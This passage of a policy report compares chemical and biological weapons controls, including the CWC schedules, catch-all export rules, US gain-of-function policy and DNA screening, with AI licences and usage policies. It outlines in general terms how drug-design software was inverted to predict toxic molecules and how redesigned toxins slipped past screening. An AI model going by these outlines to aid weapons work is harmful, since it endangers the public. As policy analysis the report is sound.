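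Governments have also coordinated export controls outside the established groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (April 2024) noted that Britain and Australia belong to the Global Export Controls Coalition, a set of governments that align their controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. Russia has no vote in the coalition, but the coalition's purpose is narrower than Wassenaar's because it targets exports to those two countries rather than to every destination.

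Brockmann warns that smaller arrangements draw experts away from the Australia Group, because governments have a limited number to send to meetings. Exporters may also face different rules for the same item if several forums set controls on the same technology.

### Consensus against speed

Critics say the export control groups are slow to make decisions on new technology because they work by consensus, meet infrequently and lack high-level political support. The Australia Group describes itself as "agile and responsive", and its record partly supports that claim. Brockmann finds that it has been the most consistent of the groups at agreeing on list changes but has made no major reform in ten years. He adds that some of the caution is deliberate, because a new technology is hard to define while its technical features are still changing, and governments do not want to lose business or hinder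 research by listing it too early.

The US cases suggest that the need for consensus is not always the main cause of delay. In 2020, Australia Group participants agreed on 24 precursors and the United States enacted the controls, all within about four months of the meeting. CDC didn't need other governments to agree, but its review took nearly five years. Governments that broadly trust one another can reach consensus quickly, especially when silence counts as approval, and an agency that decides alone can be slow if nothing forces it to finish.

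Requiring consensus does much more damage when one participant gains from blocking changes. CWC members can outvote an objector by a two-thirds majority. That rule would achieve less in the Australia Group or Wassenaar, because each government controls exports through its own law and could decline to enact a change it had voted against. Consensus at least means that no participant has rejected the control it is supposed to enforce.

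Broad agreement also helps to persuade countries outside the groups to adopt the controls. According to Brockmann, most countries that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the Australia Group's lists. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025. Many developing countries remain suspicious of the export control groups. The UN General Assembly has adopted three resolutions, proposed by China, that many governments understood as criticizing these groups for restricting peaceful technology. Controls that a few rich countries set among themselves are likely to add to that suspicion.

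A government gives up less by acting without full consensus when few other countries can supply the item. If only a few countries make a type of chip equipment, an agreement among them can restrict most of the supply, even if Russia objects. A handful of governments could list a pathogen within weeks, but if it occurs naturally in many countries, a buyer could turn to a laboratory in a country that had not listed it.

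## What happens with an agent that no list names?

Governments need months or years to add an agent to a control list, and they never list some dangerous agents. Broader rules have to cover the unlisted ones. The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban agents based on their purpose, and export law has catch-all controls for unlisted items. In biology, some newer rules describe what an organism or experiment can do, so they can apply to organisms that no list names.

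### How the CWC defines a chemical weapon

Article II of the CWC counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Under the treaty, a chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. The article mentions the schedules only as lists for verification, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition" of chemical weapons.

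Intentions are hard to prove, so the definition also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which outsiders can check. A laboratory that tests gas masks can plausibly use a few grams of nerve agent, but an owner with several tonnes in artillery shells could not credibly claim the same purpose.

Chlorine is the plainest example, since no schedule includes it and water companies and factories use it in huge amounts. Dropping it on people is still chemical warfare. In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

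Whether the use of tear gas is lawful depends on the circumstances. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but the CWC forbids it as a method of warfare. OPCW teams have visited Ukraine three times, and their reports confirm CS in several samples from the battlefield. Each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons, and finding CS in a sample does not show who released it.

### Epibatidine and the death of Navalny

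Epibatidine, a poison found in a South American frog, is not on any schedule. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine had killed Alexei Navalny in an Arctic prison colony two years earlier. He had survived a novichok poisoning in 2020.

According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, the five governments said in a joint statement that tests had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine in samples from Navalny's body. They were less certain about the cause of death, saying that poisoning was "highly likely". They blamed Russia largely by elimination, since the poison does not occur naturally there and, in their view, only the Russian state had the means and motive to give it to a prisoner.

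Russia denied the accusation and raised a legal objection. According to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*, Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the organisation could not discuss such toxins because they fall under the BWC rather than the CWC.

Tarabrin was right that the BWC covers toxins, and the five governments also alleged a possible breach of it. But the CWC covers toxins too. The OPCW's Director-General replied on 2 March that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whether an animal or a laboratory produced it. His reading follows the treaty closely, since Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". He later told the Executive Council that ricin and saxitoxin are natural toxins too, and both are in Schedule 1. Their listing is hard to explain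 on Tarabrin's reading.

The choice of treaty had practical consequences. The OPCW has inspectors, designated laboratories and a procedure for questioning a member. A complaint under the BWC goes instead to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Tarabrin also disputed the evidence, suggesting on 12 March that someone in the West might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples and complaining that the five governments had not explained how they obtained them. *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives no evidence of tampering. The question about custody is still fair. In 2020 OPCW staff watched a hospital take Navalny's samples, whereas the 2026 finding comes from national investigations. Agreement among several laboratories is little help if someone contaminated the samples before they arrived.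 But Russia had the body first and could publish its own post-mortem results.

### The request for clarification

Article IX of the CWC lets a member ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from another member. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, and the other government has ten days to answer. The five governments sent their request on 5 March 2026, and the Council's chair forwarded it the same day (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026). Russia's reply is dated 13 March, within the ten-day limit (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026).

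The Council then "decided to remain seized of the matter", which keeps the case open without a finding. On 4 May France sent another note about the request and Russia's answer, and the chair distributed France's note to members in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

The positions have hardly changed since. In July Tarabrin told the Council that Russia provides all its clarifications on time, but that some delegations want an admission of guilt instead of an explanation (RIA Novosti, July 2026). In November his deputy said that countries accusing Russia of breaching the CWC had no convincing evidence (Lenta.ru, November 2026). Radio Svoboda reported that Britain has imposed sanctions on developers of novichok and epibatidine.

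The OPCW has shown no public sign of opening its own investigation into the death. The Director-General told the Council in March that the OPCW's standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria, and that members would have to decide on any other country case by case. Under Article IX, the five governments can still ask the Council for more clarification, which may involve a group of experts, or request a special session. They can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state, though it would probably find little so long after the death. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, complained in February that members had responded to Russia's alleged violations only by issuing statements, requesting clarification and excluding Russia from leadership of the Council.

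In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany argued that the epibatidine poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian weapons programme, separate from novichok. Russia would have had to declare any facility designed mainly to develop epibatidine as a weapon, even though the chemical is unscheduled. But a single laboratory could produce the very small amount of toxin needed for one poisoning, so the death alone is weak evidence of a whole programme.

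Epibatidine might well qualify for Schedule 1. The Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, a nerve agent in that schedule. He also said that researchers had tried to develop painkillers from it but gave up because the margin between a useful dose and an overdose was too small. But listing it would have limited effect, because the 100-gram exemption for research laboratories would still apply and a fatal dose is far smaller than that.

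### Why the BWC has no list

The BWC's negotiators defined their ban by purpose alone, and it applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A list written in 1972 would have become outdated, because scientists did not identify the Ebola virus until 1976 and genetic engineering had barely begun. Members have agreed at successive review conferences that Article I applies to later scientific developments, so they do not need to amend it for each new organism.

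Governments did consider adding a list of agents for a narrower purpose, to help determine what members had to declare. It was part of a draft protocol, negotiated between 1995 and 2001, that would have introduced declarations and visits to facilities. Russia also wanted agreed definitions and threshold quantities. Other governments feared that these would narrow Article I by implying that anything outside them was allowed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The talks then collapsed.

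The ban therefore has no gaps in its coverage, but it is very hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The programme was illegal whichever organisms it used, but other governments had no inspectors to send and no declarations to check against their suspicions, so the breadth of the ban did little to help them uncover it.

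### Catch-all export controls

Catch-all controls apply a purpose test to trade. They spread in the 1990s, after the Gulf War revealed how much ordinary equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programmes. The Australia Group wrote them into its guidelines in 2002.

Under US rules, an exporter needs a licence for any item, even an ordinary one, if it knows that the buyer will use the item to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons. The government can also tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. In the European Union, an exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

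All of this depends on somebody knowing the end use. Suppose a trading company orders pumps that fall below the listed specifications and names a fertiliser plant as the destination. The seller may have no reason to doubt the order. If the plant is a front for a weapons programme, the pumps leave without a licence and the seller has probably committed no offence. Customs officers can compare a listed item with its description, but they cannot tell what an ordinary pump is for.

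A firm might also prefer not to ask. To discourage this, US rules treat a firm as knowing a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. The Commerce Department publishes warning signs, such as a customer who will not discuss the end use or who turns down routine installation and training. Such signs can alert a supplier, as they did in the 1995 plague case, but a better-prepared buyer would have given the supplier's staff less to notice.

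Government warnings help with cases that exporters cannot spot themselves, but they are often based on intelligence that officials are reluctant to share. A warning to one company also does not bind its foreign competitors. Catch-all controls therefore work best against buyers whom intelligence agencies already suspect, and are weakest against a new programme that has attracted no attention.

Remote laboratories could weaken them further. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and a 2025 RAND study identified 15 organisations offering this service. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that a customer could combine design software with a remote laboratory to obtain a complex molecule without ever handling the ingredients or equipment. Monitoring purchases would then reveal only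 part of the customer's activity. However, the laboratory's operator has the full instructions for the experiment, and so knows more about the customer's plans than a pump seller would. The working group wants operators to check their customers, learn which chemicals are on control lists and set up ways to identify suspicious requests.

### Species, experiments and sequences

Lists of species work well when people get an organism by collecting it or buying it from a supplier, but less well when a laboratory can order DNA by post or alter an unlisted organism. US officials have responded by adding rules for experiments and for genetic sequences.

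| What the rule describes | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A species or toxin | US select agent list | New organisms, and altered versions of unlisted ones |
| A type of experiment | US policies on dual-use research | Results that nobody expected, and much privately funded work |
| A genetic sequence | Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Harmful sequences that nobody has yet recognised as harmful |

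In 2011 two research groups reported that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, and scientists argued over whether journals should publish the details. In March 2012 the US government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy covered a federally funded project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and scientists expected that it could have at least one of seven effects. These included making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, defeating vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent.

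The two conditions together kept the policy narrow, and in most cases a scientist only had to check 15 names. But the list included no coronavirus, so the policy could require review of an experiment on the Ebola virus but not of the same experiment on the SARS virus. The government covered some coronavirus work separately, through a funding pause that began in 2014 and a health department framework that replaced it in 2017.

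A policy published in May 2024 combined these rules. Its first category covers all select agents and many other pathogens that require high containment, and lists nine effects instead of seven. The second category relies far less on names and covers research that scientists can reasonably expect to produce or enhance a pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people, whichever organism they start from. The scientist makes the first assessment and the institution checks it. Projects in the second category also need review by the federal department that funds them.

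The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. The National Institutes of Health, the largest US funder of medical research, told institutions to identify affected projects by 30 June. The White House deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

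The order's definition moves furthest from naming organisms. It repeats the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but replaces the list of agents with a condition that the research "could result in significant societal consequences", which the order does not define. Research on a virus can no longer fall outside the rule just because the virus isn't listed. But scientists can no longer quickly check their work against a list, and some ordinary work comes close to meeting the definition. Flu vaccine manufacturers, for example, routinely adapt viruses to grow in hens' eggs, and a change in the hosts a virus can infect is one of the seven effects. Whether such work counts depends on how officials interpret "significant societal consequences".

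Companies that make synthetic DNA need a test that a computer can apply to every order, so they compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. Staff then investigate any match and check the customer. US guidance has recommended this screening since 2010, but following it was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders.

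Under the framework, companies were at first to look for sequences from organisms and toxins on the select agent and export control lists. From October 2026, they were also to look for sequences known to make an organism cause disease or make a substance toxic, even if these came from an unlisted organism.

The National Research Council committee found that genes alone do not reliably show how dangerous an organism is, so companies can screen only for harmful functions that researchers have already demonstrated. Comparing sequences with known ones can also miss threats. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed some computer-redesigned versions of known toxins. The developers updated their programs, which then caught most of the redesigned toxins.

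Trump's May 2025 order also called for a revised framework, this time within 90 days. In July the White House published an AI plan that would require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers with robust screening and customer checks. The 90-day deadline passed in August without a revised framework, so it was unclear whether the wider October 2026 standard would apply. US officials had agreed that screening should reach beyond the lists but had not settled the rules for it.

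### Software that proposes new poisons

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* describes a 2022 experiment that raised the problem of unlisted agents in chemistry. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a company's drug-design software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to search for them instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that no list could have named.

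The researchers did not make or test any of the new molecules. The 40,000 are predictions, and some might be impossible to produce, too unstable to use or much less toxic than the software estimated. The number is also small compared with the family entries in the schedules, since the two novichok families alone cover an estimated 300 billion chemicals. A count of the molecules that fall outside every family would be more informative for anyone who maintains a control list, but the total does not provide it.

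The CWC already bans all 40,000 as weapons, because the general purpose criterion does not depend on a chemical's name. The experiment matters more for what it suggests about the effort needed to make such chemicals. The OPCW's working group notes that the need for practical experience, precursors and specialised equipment has historically made highly toxic chemicals difficult to produce. Software can now do some of the planning that once required an experienced chemist. It does not supply ingredients or equipment, although remote laboratories might reduce customers' need for their own.

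The working group had 15 members from science and industry and met during 2025. Its report estimates that thousands of chemicals resemble known chemical weapons closely enough to be about as lethal, yet fall outside current controls. It recommends that the OPCW explore using AI to map these chemicals and predict their toxicity, stability and detectability. The OPCW could also look for ways to make a known agent from unscheduled precursors. The working group calls these routes "blind spots" in the verification system.

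Such a map could help before anyone changes the schedules. Laboratories could use the predictions to prepare for a chemical they have never handled, much as they use the OPCW's existing reference data on unscheduled chemicals. A government could also use the map to propose a new family entry, but that is not among the report's 16 recommendations, and the OPCW's staff cannot propose a change themselves. A catalogue of lethal, uncontrolled chemicals would also be valuable to a weapons programme. The recommendation for the map does not specify who should have access to it, or whether members would learn of a gap before there was a plan to close it.

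The report also suggests that companies supplying chemical design software verify users' identities, filter out attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can only encourage these measures. The working group recommends keeping a list of suppliers, with particular attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. Filters and identity checks would be least effective for open-source tools, which users can install on their own computers.

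The working group wants the OPCW to develop indicators to help governments recognise misuse. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, rapid design of new precursors, and attempts to obtain or make toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". A program can easily flag a request that names a scheduled chemical, but if the chemical is unlisted, somebody has to estimate how toxic it would be and then judge why the user wants it. A software supplier may know little about the user's purpose, just as an exporter may know little about where a pump will end up.

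## What do AI licences and usage policies prohibit, and who chose the prohibitions?

Developers choose almost all AI use restrictions, and no treaty or regulator sets criteria for them. The restrictions cover many kinds of harm, but most concern false content, abuse and the treatment of individuals. In Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, fewer than a quarter explicitly mentioned weapons. The policies that now cover chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in wording, and none of those compared below cites the CWC schedules, the Australia Group's lists or the US select agent list.

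### How behavioural-use licences began

Researchers first proposed responsible AI licences in 2018. By 2022, many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but guidelines are hard to enforce. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued that developers should put their conditions into the licence, which has legal force, and used case studies to argue that this was feasible.

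Such a licence usually requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to attach the same list of forbidden uses. If a user breaks a condition, the developer can sue for infringement, provided the user has infringed a right the developer holds.

The best-known early example is the licence for BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022 by BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers. The drafters, who included Contractor, drew on the collaboration's ethical charter. They prohibited 13 uses, including breaking the law, exploiting children, impersonating people, giving medical advice and spreading falsehoods to harm others. The clause on exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

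None of the BLOOM licence's 13 prohibitions mentions weapons, so the licence covers a chemical weapon only through its ban on unlawful use. The drafters were probably thinking about the harm a text generator could do in 2022, mainly through misleading or abusive writing and bad advice.

Other developers soon reused the list. The image generator Stable Diffusion used an adapted version in August 2022, and BigCode, a sister project that built a code-generating model, wrote its own variant. For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), McDuff and colleagues interviewed people who had chosen such licences, grouped the clauses by similarity and counted adoptions. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories used a licence of this type.

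That number is weaker evidence of support than it appears. Someone who adapts a restricted model usually has to keep the restrictions, which means many of the 40,000 may carry a licence their developers didn't choose. According to Klyman, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used the licence for Meta's Llama 2 alone.

McDuff and colleagues concluded that the clauses need standard wording, because many slightly different versions confuse users and weaken the licences' effect. But they also saw a need for special clauses in fields such as medicine, and recommended "standardized customization", in which developers would use software to pick from common clauses. Standard clauses are easier to understand and compare, but they also make it easier to adopt a list without thinking. Klyman warns that developers who copy a policy are less likely to consider each provision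 carefully.

### What the 2024 survey counted

Klyman began with an existing database of developers and looked for binding restrictions in each one's terms of service, then in the licence for its main model, and then in any other document that these made binding. Klyman read the 30 policies line by line and listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, then checked every policy for each use, counting it as present only if the wording was nearly identical.

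The method shows which uses developers name but does not measure how strict their policies are. A policy that bans "violence" in one word may prohibit as much as one that lists several kinds. Anthropic's policy listed the most uses, 69 of the 127, followed by those of OpenAI and Cohere with 46 each. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed the fewest, with six.

Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each in 26 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only seven policies named weapons: those of the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. An earlier online version of the survey listed six, without Amazon, so the count depends on how one reads the policies.

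Because more policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, Klyman infers that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm or to legal liability. That is plausible, but the counts do not prove it. Abuse material and chemical weapons are already illegal, so a developer may think a general ban on unlawful content covers them. Misinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

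Developers that released their models' weights listed 24.5 prohibited uses on average, and the others listed 20. Klyman suggests that a long list is less of a burden when the developer cannot enforce it against individual users anyway. Standard licences with many clauses may also explain the difference. It may also be chance, since the number of prohibited uses varies far more within each group than between the two averages.

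Klyman also scored the similarity of each pair of policies as the share of the 127 uses on which they agree, either because both name the use or because both omit it. BigScience, BigCode and Databricks scored above 0.9 with one another, so any two of them differed on at most 12 uses, which fits the history of copied licences. But two short policies can score high without sharing any restrictions. If each had ten, they would score 0.84, because both omit the other 107 uses.

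No later study appears to have repeated this count across as many developers, and the texts have changed since. For example, Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited making "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" without naming chemical or biological weapons, but the current policy names them in detail.

### Catch-all clauses

All 30 policies in the survey prohibited content that breaks the law. Members of the CWC and the BWC must outlaw chemical and biological weapons at home, so developing one is illegal almost everywhere and breached all 30 policies, including the 23 that never mentioned weapons. A chemical weapon is illegal whether or not the chemical is on a schedule, so the policies adopt the general purpose criterion through national law without referring to it. Klyman points out that clauses against illegal content also keep up with new laws without redrafting.

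More than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses concern content that may already be illegal, such as fraud, malware and defamation. Naming them adds little legal coverage, but it shows users what concerns the developer and, in Klyman's view, helps reduce the developer's liability.

A clause that relies on the law has the same limits as the law. Much of what a poisoner would want to learn is in textbooks, and asking about it is usually not a crime, so the developer might have to guess at a criminal purpose before it could treat the question as a breach. Laws also differ between countries, and Anthropic's clause refers to the rules "in your jurisdiction".

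Under catch-all export controls, an official decides doubtful cases. A customer who is unsure whether a request would break an AI policy can ask the developer, but no public authority backs the answer.

Some developers also reserve a broader power to withhold access, which does not depend on a list of prohibited uses. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to do so where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". This covers dangerous activities that nobody foresaw, but it gives customers very little idea of what might lead them to lose access. OpenAI allows them to appeal.

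### Chemical and biological weapons in five policies

The table compares how five developers treat chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts took effect in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of open-weight models. The entry for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the terms Klyman recorded in April 2024.

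| Developer | What the policy names | Test of purpose or effect | Official list or law cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons, their precursors and delivery mechanisms; work on agents to "adjust or optimize" lethality, transmissibility and other properties | The agent clause depends on the property changed, whatever the purpose | None by name; a general reference to licensing and export controls |
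| OpenAI | Weapons development, procurement or use, including "conventional weapons or CBRNE" | None beyond the word "weapons" | None |
| Google | No chemical or biological weapons; instructions for making or obtaining "illegal or regulated substances" | Whether the content facilitates lawbreaking, terrorism or violence | None |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Materials and activities subject to US weapons laws; "illegal weapons" | Whether the activity presents a risk of death or bodily harm | Two weapons statutes and the US arms export regulations |
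| DeepSeek (2024) | No weapons; "endangering national security" and other harms to the state | Harm to the state | No weapons list; the wording draws on Chinese guidance for AI services |

OpenAI's entry is the shortest that covers these weapons by name. CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. The entry does not mention precursors or explain when a question about a toxin becomes "weapons development". The word "weapons" does make the prohibition depend on purpose, as it does in the CWC. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover a customer who studies nerve agents to design an antidote, but the customer has to infer this.

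Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. One clause covers every stage from designing a weapon to planning its deployment. Another prohibits modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to change their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. This second clause resembles the 2012 US policy on dual-use research, which also listed dangerous effects. However, the US policy subjected work on 15 named agents to review, while Anthropic's clause prohibits such work on any agent.

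Read literally, this second clause covers much ordinary medical research. A vaccine researcher who weakens a virus is adjusting its virulence, though downwards. Anthropic is very unlikely to want to stop that work, and it runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets users apply for adjusted safeguards. But the weapons section has no exception for peaceful research. The hacking section has one for security work that a system's owner has authorised. A similar exception for medical and protective research would bring the clause closer to the CWC, which defines permitted purposes in its text.

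By contrast, the closest clause in Google's policy bans content that facilitates illegal activities, such as instructions for making regulated substances. Phosgene is a regulated substance, but helping a plastics company make it legally would not facilitate a crime, so the clause seems to leave room for normal industry. Google may also make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. These exceptions are broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although Google does not explain in the policy how to obtain one.

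Four of Google's five clauses on misinformation apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive". The clauses that could cover a chemical weapon depend instead on what the content facilitates, so a user might breach them without meaning any harm.

Meta's Llama 4 policy cites the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997 and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These lead indirectly to official lists. The arms regulations include a munitions list that names chemical agents, and the 1997 Act implements the treaty that contains the schedules.

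Meta prohibits uses related to materials and activities that are "subject to" these laws, but the laws allow many of those activities. A factory that makes phosgene for foam, for example, is subject to declaration and inspection under the 1997 Act. If that factory used Llama 4 to plan production, it could fall under Meta's prohibition even if it had declared its production and otherwise complied with the law. The section's opening words limit it to activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, but phosgene production does present such a risk.

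The same developer can also set different rules for different models. Meta offers other models as a hosted service, and the terms tracked by ConductAtlas incorporate a separate acceptable use policy. Those terms require customers to obey sanctions and export controls and make them responsible for what their own users do.

### Who decides, and what reasons they give

Klyman found in 2024 that developers write their usage policies without input from users or outside partners. Large customers may negotiate exceptions, but an individual can only accept the terms or go elsewhere. Klyman argues that companies choose their restrictions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. The BigScience licence was somewhat different, because a research collaboration drafted it and no single company controlled the text, but the people who made the model still chose the rules for everyone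 who used it.

Some developers have consulted the public about how a model should behave. For example, researchers surveyed Americans and used the answers to train an Anthropic model. This affected the model's responses, but Anthropic still decided which uses to prohibit.

The published reasons are brief. Anthropic says its policy balances enabling beneficial uses with reducing potential harms, and promises to update it as risks change. It gave a fuller explanation when it added a section on computer attacks, saying that its models had become much better at acting on their own and that it had already published a report on malicious uses (Anthropic, 2025). Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the new version simplified the language and introduced no new policies.

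OpenAI publishes a log of changes that goes back to February 2021. None of its 14 entries mentions weapons, so readers cannot learn from it why the weapons clause is worded as it is. OpenAI lists factors it considers when granting an exception to a specific partner: who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It has no similar list for deciding what to forbid, and the Anthropic and Google policies don't contain one either. The Australia Group's four factors are loose, but outsiders can at least see from them which questions governments are supposed to ask.

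A developer has good reason not to explain a weapons clause in detail, because the explanation could reveal which requests the company finds hard to recognise. This reason does not apply to the general criteria, which would be no more sensitive than the 15 that CDC has published.

### How law shapes the lists

Chinese developers have the least freedom to choose what they prohibit. Rules adopted in July 2023 require providers of generative AI services to respond to users who break the law by warning them, limiting the functions they can use or ending their service. Guidance from February 2024 specified 31 risks that developers must address, including subversion of state power and "false and harmful information".

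The policies of Baidu and DeepSeek followed that guidance closely. Both prohibited content that endangers national security, leaks state secrets or overthrows "the socialist system", and Klyman found their lists highly similar overall. In April 2024, neither policy named weapons. An official list can therefore make company policies consistent, but it also makes them reflect the government's priorities.

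European law has a less direct influence. Developers have copied several of the AI Act's bans into their policies. Like the Act, OpenAI prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's clause on sorting people by biometric data lists the same traits as the Act in the same order, from race to sexual orientation. According to Somantix Ledger, a small newsletter that follows companies' terms of service, Meta added six of the Act's prohibitions to its worldwide acceptable use policy, including those on social scoring and predictive policing.

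These companies are evidently willing to use an official list when it suits their purpose. The AI Act's prohibitions are easy to copy because they already describe uses. A developer that copied the CWC schedules or the select agent list into a usage policy would also have to state what customers may not do with each item.

The US government asked for even less. In voluntary commitments to the White House, leading AI companies agreed to publish the appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but they remained free to decide what those uses were.

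### Do restrictions in a licence work?

Behavioural-use licences face legal problems as well as the difficulty of detecting what people do with a model on their own computers. They rely mainly on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. If it does not, someone who obtains a copy may not need the developer's permission, and the developer would have to argue that this person had accepted a contract. Klyman also reports an argument that a company that passes on a model has no duty to enforce the terms against the next user, and that the original developer cannot sue that user either. The restrictions may also not cover other software that uses the model's output.

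Cloud companies could enforce the terms on developers' behalf, but they offer many models with different rules. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 for similarity with each of the other six. Klyman found little evidence that such distributors had built systems to enforce each developer's policy.

Another objection is that these licences are not open source. This matters to programmers, who combine components from many sources and want to know that the terms are compatible. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" licence after the "janky" ones for Llama. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, called it "a true open source licence"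 but noted that Meta had not released the training data (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

People who dislike a weapons clause in one licence can also choose another model, just as buyers can get around an export control that only one supplier country applies. Mistral was among the seven developers whose policies named weapons in 2024, but that restriction applied to its hosted service. Anyone could download the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause. Klyman also lists a Microsoft model and an xAI model as examples without use restrictions.

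Supporters reply that the licences still deter law-abiding companies, as Klyman expects, because breaking one is a legal risk. Meta's Llama licences increase that risk by requiring users to cover Meta's losses if someone else brings a claim over their use of the model. Distributors also make customers responsible for compliance, as Databricks does in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, which lists the licence and use policy for each model on its platform.

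There is indirect evidence that companies pay attention to use restrictions. Klyman suggests that some developers leave them out because cautious lawyers might steer business customers towards a model without them. That would make sense only if the customers' lawyers read the terms. Neither Klyman's survey nor the adoption figures from McDuff and colleagues measure how often a restriction has stopped a harmful project.

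Badly drafted clauses can also stop harmless work if law-abiding companies follow them. The Llama 2 policy prohibited uses related to operating "heavy machinery", without defining the term. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta could plausibly have claimed a breach, and a careful company might have dropped the project. Weapon makers would ignore such a clause, so its main benefit is probably preventing careless or borderline commercial uses.

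For Muse Glimmer, Meta relied more on assessing the model before release. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that accompanies the download, reports tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving and rates the chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, says the release is also subject to a usage policy. But the Apache 2.0 licence permits any use, so it is unclear how such a policy would bind someone who only downloads the weights.

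## How are AI use restrictions revised?

A developer that hosts its own model can change the rules for all its customers at once. It publishes a new usage policy with an effective date, and can then act against anyone who breaks it. No other company or government has to agree, so revision is much faster than for chemical schedules or pathogen lists. However, customers usually hear about a change only after the company has decided on it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has far less power over the terms.

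OpenAI and Anthropic have left the fullest public record of their revisions. OpenAI keeps a log of changes, and Anthropic keeps an archive of old versions. These are the main revisions since the start of 2024:

| In effect from | Developer | Notice | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | None | Removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses; kept a ban on weapons | Clearer rules and more guidance for each service |
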